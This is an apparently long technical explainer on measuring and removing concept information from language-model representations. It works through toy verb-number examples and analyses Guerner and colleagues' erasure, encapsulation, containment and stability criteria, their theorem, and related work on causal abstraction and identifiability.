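Here Acc is the task classifier's accuracy on these examples, and Acc_clean is a clean classifier's accuracy on them. If the clean classifier is right 80% of the time and the task classifier 60%, the score is 0.25. Adversarial removal lowered the score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero, and made no significant difference on the tweets.

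### Using the language model's own predictions

The spuriousness score requires a task label and a clean classifier for comparison. For a language model, Guerner and colleagues replace both with the model's own task of predicting the next word. They call their measure of concept information intrinsic because it comes from the language model's own distribution and needs no added classifier.

To estimate it, they generate text from the model and record the representation at every step, which gives a sample from the distribution p(h). The model's output layer then gives the probability of each next word, p(x | h). Finally, each word has a label for the concept. In their experiments, the labels come from fixed lists of pairs such as "walks" and "walk". The joint distribution is

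p(x, c, h) = p(h) p(x | h) p(c | x).

Suppose that, for some h, the model gives "walks" a probability of 0.5, "goes" 0.3 and "walk" 0.2. The probability of a singular verb is then 0.8. Doing this for every sampled representation gives

I(C;H) = Ent(C) − E[ Ent(C | H = h) ].

The intrinsic measure doesn't require training a probe to predict C from H. C is the label of a word that the model itself draws, so no probe can predict C better than the model's own probabilities. The measure is also narrower than probing, because it doesn't count information in H that has no effect on the next word. For example, H might still encode whether a noun in an earlier sentence was singular or plural. A probe trained on that noun's label could detect this, but the intrinsic measure wouldn't count it unless it affected the upcoming verb.

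### A model with two words

An exact measure doesn't solve the problem of correlation, as Guerner and colleagues show with a toy example. A model produces only two words, "goes" with probability 0.7 and "walk" with probability 0.3. The first coordinate of its representation H encodes the verb (1 for "go", −1 for "walk"), and the second encodes the verb's number (1 for singular, −1 for plural). H is therefore (1, 1) before "goes" and (−1, −1) before "walk".

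H determines the number of the next word, so I(C;H) equals the entropy of a 70:30 split, 0.88 bits. The correct P should delete the second coordinate, which encodes number. This leaves the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They still determine the number, because this model only uses "go" in the singular and "walk" in the plural, so I(C;PH) is still 0.88 bits.

By this standard, deleting the correct axis achieves nothing, and deleting the verb axis by mistake would get the same score. The information reaches zero only if P sends both vectors to the same point, which also destroys all information about the verb. Mean projection and LEACE would do this, because the difference between the class means is the diagonal (2, 2).

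No method of perfect removal can avoid this loss. Such a method can preserve at most Ent(H | C) bits, which is zero here because the number determines H. SPLINCE doesn't help either, because the covariances of H with the verb and with the verb's number are parallel. One could instead condition on a task label, here the verb, and require only that PH add no information about the number beyond what the verb provides. Guerner and colleagues still require zero information but measure it on a different distribution.

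### Building the counterfactual distribution

The new distribution, q, breaks the correlation between the two parts of the representation. For a given P, the construction has four steps:

1. Split each representation into its part in the remaining subspace, Ph, and its part in the concept subspace, (I − P)h. In the toy case these are the verb part and the number part.
2. Find how often each part takes each value, ignoring the other part. The verb part is (1, 0) with probability 0.7 and (−1, 0) with probability 0.3. The number part is (0, 1) with probability 0.7 and (0, −1) with probability 0.3.
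3. Draw one value for each part independently, and add them. The verb part from one context can now meet the number part from another.
4. Pass the sum to the model's output layer, which predicts the next word as usual.

Writing a for a value of PH and b for a value of (I − P)H, the result is

q(x, a, b) = p(PH = a) · p((I − P)H = b) · p(x | H = a + b).

The toy model reads the verb from the first coordinate and the number from the second, so it produces four words instead of two:

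| Recombined vector | Next word | Probability under p | Probability under q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | goes | 0.70 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| (1, −1) | go | 0 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| (−1, 1) | walks | 0 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| (−1, −1) | walk | 0.30 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

The singular form now has a probability of 0.7 whether the verb is "go" (0.49/0.70) or "walk" (0.21/0.30). Knowing the verb no longer helps to predict its number, so I_q(C;PH) = 0. The number axis still determines the number and carries 0.88 bits. If P had deleted the verb axis by mistake, the four probabilities would be the same, but the number axis would remain and I_q(C;PH) would be 0.88. The measure now distinguishes the right deletion from the wrong one. Guerner and colleagues define their four criteria (erasure, encapsulation, containment and stability) on q.

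However, the two-word model is too simple for using q to rule out every wrong answer. If P deletes the diagonal instead, the remaining part of both representations is (0, 0), so recombining the parts only gives back the original vectors. Then q is the same as p, and the remaining subspace again has zero bits of information about number.

Deleting the diagonal fails when the correlation is imperfect. Suppose the model produces "goes" 60% of the time, "go" and "walks" 10% each, and "walk" 20%, and chooses at random whenever a coordinate is zero. Under q, deleting the number axis still leaves zero bits of information, but deleting the diagonal leaves 0.06 bits. Under the original distribution p, deleting the number axis would leave 0.19 bits.

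Independence also makes the quantity easier to calculate. Under p, finding the probability of a singular verb for a given value a of PH would require many contexts that share this value. In a real model, two contexts almost never do. Under q, one can combine a with the concept parts of n sampled representations h₁, …, hₙ and average the model's predictions:

q(c | PH = a) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ p(c | H = a + (I − P)hᵢ).

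### What is counterfactual about q?

Using q means asking what word the model would produce if the concept part of its representation came from a different context and everything else stayed the same. When the toy model is about to produce "goes", swapping in the number part from a plural context makes it produce "go". This is a counterfactual about the model's internal state. No text has to lead the model to that state, and the resulting word doesn't have to fit the original sentence.

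The name comes from the study of causation, where intervening on a variable means setting its value directly, which cuts its links to whatever normally determines it. In ordinary text, the context influences both the choice of verb and its number, which can make them correlated. Drawing the number part independently removes this correlation but keeps the model's rule for turning a representation into a word.

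### The objection about unnatural vectors

The model may never produce some of the recombined vectors. In the toy case, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have a total probability of 0.42 under q, but the model never produces either. Training may not have determined what the model outputs for these vectors, yet the result of zero bits depends on those outputs.

This is probably common in real networks too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, study experiments that replace some coordinates of one representation with those of another. If the natural representations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that such combinations eventually leave the natural set unless that set is a box aligned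 with the axes. They also measured three common kinds of intervention on real networks, including one that swaps subspaces between inputs. In each case, the edited representations differed from natural ones more than natural samples differed from each other.

Guerner and colleagues reply that they are designing a metric, not describing the data. They use q only to find which part of the representation controls grammatical number, and they don't claim that "go" makes up 21% of the model's output.

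The toy case supports this reply. A second model could ignore the number axis and always produce "goes" when the first coordinate is 1 and "walk" when it is −1. The two models behave identically on natural vectors, so they can't be told apart using those vectors alone. They differ on the recombined vectors, where the second model produces "goes" at (1, −1). Under q, its verb axis has the full 0.88 bits of information about number, which is correct because the verb axis is the only one it uses.

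The reply is less convincing if the model behaves strangely on such vectors. Grant and colleagues consider a departure harmless to claims about a model's behaviour if later layers give the same output with or without it. They consider it harmful if it activates pathways that natural inputs don't, because the model may then produce the expected output for the wrong reason. They stress that whether a departure matters depends on the claim, and that finding one doesn't make an experiment invalid.

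The danger is smaller when H is the last layer's representation, as in Guerner and colleagues' experiments, because only a linear map and the softmax remain. If "goes" and "go" have output vectors o₁ and o₂, the part of their log-odds that depends on the representation is

(o₁ − o₂)ᵀPh + (o₁ − o₂)ᵀ(I − P)h.

The concept part adds the same amount whatever it is combined with, so there are no later pathways for an unusual combination to activate. But in a middle layer, many nonlinear steps remain, and a low score under q could reflect behaviour that never occurs on real text.

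Avitan and colleagues address the same problem of correlated concepts by keeping MANCE's edits close to natural representations. They want the edited vectors to be usable afterwards, so an unnatural vector is a defect. Guerner and colleagues use the recombined vectors only to score a projection and then discard them. Staying close to natural vectors also would not work for scoring the toy case, because its only natural vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and moving from one to the other changes both the verb and the number.

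## What do erasure, encapsulation, containment and stability each require?

Any projection P splits a representation H into two components:

H∥ = (I − P)H and H⊥ = PH.

H∥ is the part in the concept subspace, and H⊥ is the part perpendicular to that subspace. Guerner and colleagues use four quantities to judge whether P has put the right information in each part. Each quantity is the number of bits by which P falls short of the ideal, and they require each to be below a small tolerance ε. They define all four under q, the distribution in which the two parts are drawn independently.

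### Two criteria for removal

Erasure requires that the remaining component contain almost no information about the concept:

I_q(C;H⊥) < ε.

If the concept is grammatical number, a model given only H⊥, with the concept component drawn at random, can no longer predict whether "walks" or "walk" fits the context.

Encapsulation requires that the concept component contain almost everything the whole representation does about the concept:

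I_q(C;H) − I_q(C;H∥) < ε.

By the data-processing inequality, this difference is never negative, because H∥ is a function of H.

Both criteria concern where the information about C is, and neither limits what else P deletes. Guerner and colleagues point out that this matters if a model encodes a concept nonlinearly. A linear projection may then have to delete extra dimensions to remove the concept, and those dimensions may contain other information.

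### Two criteria for preservation

Containment requires that the concept component contain almost nothing about the next word X beyond the concept:

I_q(X;H∥ | C) < ε.

Containment has to condition on C because the concept is itself information about the next word. If H∥ reveals that the next verb is singular, it rules out "walk" and "go", as it should. It violates containment only if it also helps to choose between "walks" and "goes". *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) uses "containment" to mean something closer to erasure and encapsulation combined.

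Stability requires that the remaining component keep almost all the other information about the next word:

I_q(X;H | C) − I_q(X;H⊥ | C) < ε.

This difference can't be negative either. Without the conditioning, even a perfect P would fail, because deleting the number of a verb always makes the next word harder to predict. Like the intrinsic measure of concept information, stability measures only information that affects the next word, so P can delete any other information and still satisfy stability.

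Guerner and colleagues formally define containment and stability only for a projection P that already meets the erasure criterion. But the formulas are well defined for any P, so one can use them to compare good projections with bad ones.

### The four criteria in the toy model

In the two-word model from the previous section, the first coordinate of H encodes the verb and the second encodes its number. The model produces only "goes" (70%) and "walk" (30%), while q also assigns probability to "go" and "walks".

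Suppose the concept subspace is the number axis, which is the right answer. The four shortfalls are then:

- Erasure: H⊥ gives the verb, which is independent of the number under q, so I_q(C;H⊥) = 0.
- Encapsulation: both H and H∥ determine the number, so the shortfall is 0.88 − 0.88 = 0.
- Containment: once the number is known, H∥ is known too and can't add anything. The shortfall is 0.
- Stability: once the number is known, only the verb is uncertain, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. Both H and H⊥ determine it, so the shortfall is 0.88 − 0.88 = 0.

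If the concept subspace is the verb axis instead, q stays the same but the two components swap roles, and all four conditions fail by 0.88 bits. Erasure fails because the remaining component now determines the number, and encapsulation fails because the concept component carries no information about the number. Containment fails because the concept component determines the verb, and stability fails because the remaining component carries no information about the verb.

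The identity map, P = I, removes nothing, so H∥ is always zero and H⊥ equals H. Containment and stability therefore hold perfectly, while erasure and encapsulation each fail by 0.88 bits.

The zero map, P = 0, instead puts all of H in the concept component. Suppose the model produces "goes", "go", "walks" and "walk" equally often, with H at the four points (±1, ±1). H⊥ is always zero, so erasure holds, and H∥ = H, so encapsulation holds. But H∥ also determines the verb, which is 1 bit of information beyond grammatical number, so containment fails by 1 bit. H⊥ has lost that bit, so stability also fails by 1 bit.

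| Model | Concept subspace | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words | Number axis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words | Verb axis | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Two words | Nothing (P = I) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Four words | Whole plane (P = 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, use a similar pair of measures for methods that edit representations. Completeness is how thoroughly an edit changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it affects other properties. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, so they combine the two with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Every method they tested showed a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity. Guerner and colleagues don't combine their four criteria into a single score, so a projection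 has to meet all of them.

### When a projection passes but shouldn't

The zero map fails in the four-word model but passes all four criteria in the two-word model. If P = 0, H⊥ has only one possible value, so q equals the model's own distribution p. Because the number determines the word in the two-word model, I_q(X;H | C) = 0. Containment and stability hold because there is no other information to preserve.

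Guerner and colleagues fix the dimension of the concept subspace at the number of concept values minus one. With two values, singular and plural, the subspace must be a line. This excludes both P = 0, which deletes the whole plane, and P = I, which deletes nothing.

The rule excludes less than it seems to. If "not applicable" counts as a third value, the concept subspace has two dimensions, which in the toy model is the whole plane. In a real network, where H has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, deleting two of them is still very different from deleting everything. Even with two values, the rule allows the concept subspace to be the diagonal through (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Deleting the diagonal sends both of the model's representations to zero, as P = 0 does, so it also passes all four criteria. It also brings I(C;H⊥) to zero under p, although Guerner and colleagues write that only P = 0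 would do so in this example.

Both wrong answers depend on the perfect correlation between verb and number. In the previous section's version with an imperfect correlation, where the model produces all four words, the criteria pick out the number axis:

| Concept subspace | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number axis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
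| Whole plane (P = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The diagonal narrowly fails the erasure criterion, but would pass with a tolerance of 0.1 bits. It fails the other three.

A different loophole arises because q depends on P. Encapsulation compares H∥ with the whole representation under q, but the whole may contain much less information about the concept under q than under p. Suppose there are 100 equally likely contexts, half singular and half plural, each with its own value of H∥ and of H⊥. The model gets the number right when the two values come from the same context and guesses otherwise. Under p, H determines the number, so I(C;H) is 1 bit. Under q, the values match only 1% of the time, so I_q(C;H) is 0.01 bits. The shortfalls for erasure and encapsulation can't exceed 0.01 bits, so P passes both at any tolerance above that, although neither component has captured the concept.

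In their experiments, Guerner and colleagues divide I_q(C;H∥) by I(C;H), the information under p. That ratio would be close to zero here, which would reveal the failure. A final layer that computes linear scores for two words can't behave like this, but a series of nonlinear layers could.

### Encapsulation implies erasure, but not the reverse

Erasure does not imply encapsulation, although Guerner and colleagues introduce encapsulation as though it did. The four equally likely words from the earlier example show this if the concept is whether a word has exactly four letters. "Goes" and "walk" have four letters, while "go" has two and "walks" has five, so the concept is the exclusive-or of the verb and its grammatical number. Knowing only the verb or only the number leaves the chance of four letters at 50%, but knowing both determines whether the word has four letters.

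Let the concept subspace be the number axis. The remaining component gives the verb, which reveals nothing about the concept, so erasure holds perfectly. The concept component gives the number, which also reveals nothing about the concept, so encapsulation fails by the full 1 bit. The information is still present in the two components together, but in neither alone. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) uses exclusive-or as the standard example of synergy, where a whole contains information that none of its parts does.

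The implication does hold in the other direction, because the two components are independent under q. By the chain rule for mutual information, the encapsulation shortfall is

I_q(C;H) − I_q(C;H∥) = I_q(C;H⊥ | H∥),

which is what the remaining component adds about the concept for someone who already knows the concept component. Now split the information that H⊥ has about the pair (C, H∥) in two ways:

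I_q(H⊥;H∥) + I_q(C;H⊥ | H∥) = I_q(C;H⊥) + I_q(H∥;H⊥ | C).

The first term is zero under q, so the encapsulation shortfall equals the erasure shortfall plus I_q(H∥;H⊥ | C). This conditional mutual information can't be negative, so erasure holds within ε whenever encapsulation does.

The extra term measures how dependent the two components become once the concept is known. In the four-letter example, the verb and the number are independent, but if the word has four letters, "go" implies singular and "walk" implies plural. The extra term is therefore 1 bit, which is the entire encapsulation shortfall.

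Many concepts would fall between the two extremes. Suppose the concept is whether the word ends in "-es", which only "goes" does. H has 0.81 bits of information about this, while the verb alone and the number alone each have 0.31 bits. With the number axis as the concept subspace, the erasure shortfall is 0.31 bits and the encapsulation shortfall is 0.50 bits. The difference of 0.19 bits is information that only the verb and number together provide.

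Encapsulation does not imply erasure under p, because the components can be correlated. In the original two-word model, the number axis contains all 0.88 bits of information about number, but so does the verb axis. Encapsulation would therefore hold under p, and erasure would fail.

### When information adds up across the two subspaces

In the main text of their paper, Guerner and colleagues state that concept information splits into a sum:

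I_q(C;H) = I_q(C;H⊥) + I_q(C;H∥).

The four-letter example shows that this equation does not hold in general, since the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. Proposition A.1 in the paper's appendix assumes that P meets both the erasure and the encapsulation criteria, and proves the equation in the limit as ε goes to zero. The equation follows almost immediately from these assumptions, because erasure makes the first term on the right vanish and encapsulation makes the second equal to the left side.

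The identity above gives the exact condition. Subtracting the erasure shortfall from both sides leaves

I_q(C;H) − I_q(C;H∥) − I_q(C;H⊥) = I_q(H∥;H⊥ | C).

The sum is therefore correct exactly when the two components, which are independent under q, stay independent once the concept is known. Griffith and Koch give a version of this formula for any number of parts, with an extra term that subtracts the dependence among the parts. That term is zero under q, so the parts cannot add up to more than the whole. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Single-letterization. Probability of error. Entropy rate*, a chapter of lecture notes on information theory, proves the same inequality for any set of independent inputs. Under p the parts can add up to more than the whole, and in the two-word model they add up to 1.76 bits, twice what H contains.

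The proposition therefore doesn't need to assume erasure separately. If encapsulation holds within ε, the two sides of the equation differ by less than ε.

However, a correct sum is not evidence that P has found the right subspace. If the concept subspace in the two-word model is the verb axis, the concept component has 0 bits of information about the number and the remaining component has 0.88. These add up to the correct total, even though P fails all four criteria.

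### Two of the criteria are enough

A similar argument connects the preservation criteria. The stability shortfall equals I_q(X;H∥ | H⊥, C), what the concept component adds about the next word for someone who knows both the remaining component and the concept. Splitting the information that H∥ has about the pair (X, H⊥), given C, in two ways yields

I_q(X;H∥ | C) + I_q(H∥;H⊥ | X, C) = I_q(H∥;H⊥ | C) + I_q(X;H∥ | H⊥, C).

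The first term on the left is the containment shortfall. The first term on the right is at most the encapsulation shortfall, and the second is the stability shortfall, so the containment shortfall can't exceed the sum of the encapsulation and stability shortfalls. If encapsulation and stability both hold within ε, then erasure holds within ε and containment within 2ε.

Stability doesn't imply containment. In the four-letter example, if the number axis is the concept subspace, the remaining component gives the verb. Stability holds because the verb determines the word once we know whether the word has four letters. But containment fails by 1 bit, because the number also determines the word given the same information.

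Neither encapsulation nor stability can be dropped:

- Suppose a model has only two words, "walks" and "walk", and produces "walks" when the two coordinates of H have the same sign. All four combinations of signs are equally common. If the concept is number and the concept subspace is either axis, erasure holds, and so do containment and stability, because the number determines the word. Encapsulation fails by 1 bit.
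- Suppose the concept component is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2 and its sign gives the number. The remaining component is 1 or −1, also equally often. If the concept component is at distance 1 from zero, the model produces a form of "go" when the remaining component is 1 and a form of "walk" when it is −1. At distance 2, it does the reverse. Erasure and encapsulation hold. Containment holds too, since the distance alone doesn't reveal the verb. But the remaining component alone doesn't reveal it either, so stability fails by 1 bit.

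In the second example, P deletes something the model needs to interpret what remains, and only stability detects this. The other two criteria still help with diagnosis. If encapsulation fails, the erasure shortfall shows how much of the missing information is in the remaining component alone and how much is available only from the components together.

Some concepts have no projection that meets all the criteria. With the four-letter concept and equally likely words, deleting the whole plane satisfies erasure and encapsulation, but containment and stability each fail by 1 bit because the four-letter words "goes" and "walk" become indistinguishable. Deleting a single line, at any angle, does not encapsulate the concept, and neither does deleting nothing. Guerner and colleagues added the preservation criteria with this situation in mind.

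### The criteria and linear guardedness can disagree

Linear guardedness depends only on the kernel of P, but the four criteria also depend on its range, because the range determines how H splits into two components. The definitions require P to be orthogonal, but the same formulas can apply to oblique projections.

The two-dimensional example used earlier to explain LEACE has x₁ = A + C and x₂ = A, where A and C are independent coin flips. Suppose A is the verb and C is its number, and the model reads the verb from the sign of x₂ and the number from the sign of x₁ − x₂. If either quantity is zero, the model chooses the corresponding value at random. The table lists the information about number that PH contains under p, then the four shortfalls under q.

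| Projection | I(C;PH) under p | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, deletes (1, 0) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0 |
| LEACE, deletes (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Orthogonal, deletes (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two projections have the same kernel, and both leave only the value of A, so no classifier can recover the number from either output. But LEACE's concept component is x₁ − x₂, which is C itself, while the orthogonal projection's is x₁, which mixes the number with the verb. When q combines x₁ from one context with x₂ from another, the model subtracts the mismatched x₂ and often gets a different number. The orthogonal projection therefore fails three of the criteria, although it removes the concept completely from the representations the model actually produces.

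The third projection has the opposite problem. It passes all four criteria because its concept component is again C, but its remaining component is proportional to 2A + C, which takes a different value for each combination of verb and number. A newly trained classifier could predict the number from that component without error. The class means also differ, so PH is not even linearly guarded. Correlation between verb and number does not explain this, because the two are independent here.

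The disagreement arises because erasure under q concerns what the model's own output layer draws from the remaining component. This model determines number from x₁ − x₂, which is always zero after the third projection, so it can't use the information that is still there. That standard is right for finding the part of a representation that controls the model's choice of number, but wrong for keeping gender out of vectors that a hospital or employer passes on, because the recipient can train a new classifier on them.

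## Under what assumptions do theorems guarantee the four criteria?

The four criteria score a given projection P. In Theorem 4.1, Guerner and colleagues explain why a projection would meet them. Roughly, if a concept controls one component of the representation and the context controls the other, then setting the concept from outside makes all four criteria hold exactly. The theorem is correct, but its assumptions are strong, and ordinary language models don't satisfy them.

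### The assumed causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. The graph in the theorem treats the concept C as a hidden variable whose value is fixed before the model chooses the next word:

- The context influences C but does not fully determine it. After "The sheep", for example, the next verb could be "walks" or "walk".
- C sets the concept component, H∥.
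- The context sets the remaining component, H⊥.
- H∥ and H⊥ together give the probabilities of the next word, X.

C does not influence H⊥ in this graph, but the two can still be correlated because the context influences both. The path from C to H⊥ through the context is called a backdoor path because it starts with an arrow into C.

The do-operator removes the correlation. The operation do(C = c) sets C to c from outside, which deletes every arrow into C and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. This is different from selecting the cases in which C equals c. In the two-word model, which produces "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30%, the verb is always "walk" in the plural cases. But do(C = plural) does not change the verb component, so the model produces "go" 70% of the time and "walk" 30%.

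Suppose that someone draws c from its usual distribution and then sets C to that value. The graph implies that the joint distribution is

p_do(x, h⊥, h∥, c) = p(x | h⊥, h∥) p(h⊥) p(h∥ | c) p(c).

The theorem states that under this distribution all four shortfalls are below every positive ε, so they are zero.

### The proof, criterion by criterion

Erasure follows from summing the formula over all words and all values of the concept component. The first and third factors each sum to 1, which leaves p(h⊥) p(c), so H⊥ is independent of C and I(C;H⊥) = 0. This step works because, in the graph, C has no influence on H⊥ and the intervention has cut the arrow from the context to C.

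The encapsulation shortfall equals I(C;H⊥ | H∥). The published proof replaces this with I(C;H⊥), which is zero, on the grounds that H⊥ and H∥ are independent. Their independence is not sufficient, because in the example where the concept was having exactly four letters, the components were independent and I(C;H⊥) was zero, but the encapsulation shortfall was 1 bit. The step requires H⊥ to be independent of C and H∥ jointly. The proof's conclusion is still correct because the graph provides this joint independence, since the formula is p(h⊥) multiplied by factors in which h⊥ appears only to predict the word.

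The proof of containment also assumes that C completely determines H∥. The shortfall in containment, I(X;H∥ | C), can't exceed Ent(H∥ | C), the uncertainty about the concept component that remains once C is known. If C determines H∥, this entropy is zero and containment holds. The formula for p_do does not imply the assumption, since p(h∥ | c) could spread over many values. The proof adds the assumption in a note beside one of the equations.

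Stability is guaranteed under the same assumption, because its shortfall, I(X;H∥ | H⊥, C), also can't exceed Ent(H∥ | C). The published proof instead gets zero by equating the stability shortfall with the containment shortfall, but the two are not equal in general. In the previous section's example where the concept component's distance from zero determined how the model used the remaining component, containment held and stability failed by 1 bit. The shortfalls are equal here only because both are zero when C determines H∥.

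### When the concept component varies

A small change to that example shows what happens without the extra assumption. Let the concept component be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The hidden concept is grammatical number and gives the sign, while chance gives the distance from zero. The model's words are now:

| Concept component | Number | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | singular | goes |
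| 2 | singular | walks |
| −1 | plural | go |
| −2 | plural | walk |

The context sets the remaining component, which has no effect on the word. This distribution has the form of p_do. Erasure and encapsulation hold, since the concept component alone determines number. But within the singular cases, the concept component also determines whether the verb is "go" or "walk", so containment fails by 1 bit. The remaining component carries no information about the verb, so stability also fails by 1 bit.

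The assumption that C determines H∥ is stronger than necessary. Given the rest of the graph, containment and stability both hold exactly when variation in H∥ within one concept value never changes the next-word probabilities. If the model in this example used only the sign of H∥, containment and stability would both hold despite the four possible values.

The difference matters because the strong version would confine a binary concept to two points in the concept subspace. In a real network, H∥ takes a different value in almost every context. Guerner and colleagues allow for such variation in their own formula for an intervention,

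p(x | H⊥ = a, do(C = c)) = Σ over g of p(x | H = a + (I − P)g) p(g | c),

where g ranges over representations of contexts with concept value c. If C determined H∥, every g in the sum would have the same concept component, and one example would be enough.

### The interventional distribution and q

The criteria are defined on q, which draws the two components independently. Summing p_do over c gives p(x | h⊥, h∥) p(h⊥) p(h∥), the probability q assigns to the components and the next word. Guerner and colleagues motivate q by arguing that intervening on the concept makes the components independent, so a metric for finding the concept subspace should treat them as independent.

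C can still mean different things in the two distributions. It is the hidden cause of the concept component under p_do and the label of the word that the model produces under q. The theorem doesn't assume that these agree.

For example, the previous section's model produces "walks" when the two components have the same sign and "walk" when they differ. Encapsulation fails by 1 bit under q because neither component alone reveals the word's grammatical number. But all four shortfalls are zero under p_do if H∥ is always 1 or −1, a hidden concept determines its value, and the context sets H⊥.

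Guaranteeing the criteria as Guerner and colleagues define them also requires assuming that the word's label always matches the hidden concept. The two distributions are then identical, so the proof applies to q.

### Ordinary language models have no hidden concept variable

In GPT-2 or Llama, the representation is a deterministic function of the context, and randomness enters only when the model samples a word. In the assumed graph, the representation is instead a function of both the context and the hidden concept, so the same context can lead to different representations.

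Guerner and colleagues acknowledge that this is unusual but call it "a minor departure from reality that greatly enables our model". They cite a 2016 model by Bowman and colleagues as one with random representations. They also say that their assumptions may not fully hold in practice and that they test them with data.

One ambiguous context is enough to make the theorem's assumptions incompatible with a useful concept subspace. An ordinary model gives "The sheep" the same representation every time, so if the next verb's number is still open at that point, the concept component must be the same whether the hidden value is singular or plural. The theorem also assumes that the hidden value alone determines this component. The component would then have to be the same for singular and plural in every context, so it would contain no information about number.

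Anyone can still apply the intervention formula to an ordinary model by taking the concept component from one context, adding it to the remaining component from another, and seeing what the model predicts. But the theorem can't establish in advance that the model will pass the criteria. It is better understood as a check that the definitions are consistent with each other. Guerner and colleagues describe it similarly, saying it shows that the graph is consistent with their definitions, and that the four criteria are what one would expect an intervention on a concept to produce.

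### Existence, uniqueness and the converse

The theorem assumes a projection P for which the graph is correct, but does not show that a given model has one. Guerner and colleagues keep this condition throughout, describing what would follow to the extent that such a subspace exists.

It also does not show that P is unique. In the two-word model, the number axis satisfies all the assumptions, but so does the diagonal through (1, 1) and (−1, −1). With the diagonal as the concept subspace, H⊥ is always zero and the number determines H∥. The intervention do(C = plural) gives "go" 70% of the time with the number axis, but always gives "walk" with the diagonal. We could not tell which subspace is right from any amount of the model's text, because the model never produces a plural form of "go".

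A removal method may not find a good subspace even when one exists. Guerner and colleagues found P with LEACE, because optimising their own criteria would require nested sums over all possible representations. When verb and number are correlated, LEACE deletes a direction that mixes the two. In the four-word version of the toy model with an imperfect correlation, the number axis meets all four criteria, but LEACE deletes the direction (1.05, 2). Deleting it orthogonally gives shortfalls of 0.01 bits for erasure, 0.09 for encapsulation, 0.16 for containment and 0.25 for stability, so someone who measured only erasure could think that LEACE had found the right subspace.

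The converse of the theorem also fails, since a projection can meet all four criteria when the graph is wrong. Suppose the model produces "goes", "go", "walks" and "walk" equally often. H has a verb coordinate v and a number coordinate n, each 1 or −1, and a third coordinate that is always zero and that the output layer ignores. Instead of the number axis, let the concept subspace be the tilted line through (0, 0.8, 0.6). The components are

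H∥ = (0, 0.64n, 0.48n) and H⊥ = (v, 0.36n, −0.48n).

When q combines components from two contexts, the number coordinate is 0.64 times the n of the context supplying the concept component plus 0.36 times the n of the other. Its sign therefore always matches the first n, and all four shortfalls are zero. But the remaining component still contains n, so the hidden concept influences both components, contrary to the graph. Any tilt below 45 degrees would also pass, so the criteria don't identify a unique subspace here, even though verb and number are independent.

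### What causal abstraction adds

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) are more cautious in *Causal Abstraction* about what removing a concept can show. Their theory defines when a simple causal model accurately summarizes a neural network. They map states of the network to states of the simple model, and interventions on the network to interventions on the simple model. The summary is exact if intervening on the network and then mapping to the simple model always gives the same result as mapping first and then intervening on the simple model.

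They describe concept erasure using a model with only three variables: the input, the output and a switch that records whether the concept has been erased. The network produces its normal output when the switch is off. Turning the switch on makes the output worse in a specified way on the relevant inputs and leaves it unchanged on the others. For example, erasing the concept "dog" should lead to wrong captions for pictures of dogs but not for other pictures.

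This model has no variable for the concept itself, which would take values such as singular and plural. Geiger and colleagues conclude that removing a concept can test whether a network uses it, but not how.

Guerner and colleagues reply that their own graph includes the concept as a variable. They argue that their criteria show whether and how a model uses a concept, because they measure how predictions change when only the concept component or only the remaining component is known. This argument has some merit, because replacing H∥ with values from other contexts is more informative than deleting it. The replacement resembles what Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention, which sets part of a network to the value it would have on a different input.

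But the criteria measure only amounts of information, which leaves out part of how the concept is used. Suppose the model produces words as follows, with all four combinations equally common:

| Remaining component | Number is singular | Number is plural |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | goes | walk |
| −1 | walks | go |

Suppose the number alone determines the concept component, and vice versa. The assumed graph is correct, and all four criteria hold under both p_do and q. Stability holds because the remaining component determines the word once the number is known. But changing the number from singular to plural turns "goes" into "walk", so the intervention changes which verb is used as well as its number.

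Causal abstraction would detect this if the simple model had separate variables for the verb and its number, because that model would predict "go". Distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and colleagues discuss, uses such predictions to find subspaces. It swaps a subspace between inputs and adjusts the subspace until the network's outputs match those of the simple model after the corresponding change. This allows a stronger test, but the researcher has to specify in advance what should happen to the other variables.

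Geiger and colleagues also distinguish controlling a network from explaining it. Adding a vector to a representation may produce one that no input would produce, and may change the output even if the altered part of the representation is normally the same for every input. Such an experiment can show how to control the network without showing how it normally computes its answer.

### Can the model's behaviour identify the subspace?

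A quantity is identifiable if only one value fits the available data, ignoring harmless differences such as the choice of axes. The examples above show that a concept subspace is not, in general, identifiable from a model's output. Several recent results clarify which parts of the problem can be solved with further assumptions.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) compares language models that have identical next-word probabilities but different representations. These probabilities depend on a representation only through its dot products with differences between output vectors, so any distortion along directions that never affect those products leaves the probabilities unchanged. The paper proves that two models have the same probabilities exactly when the parts of their representations that do affect the products are related by an invertible linear map, with a matching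 relation between their output vectors.

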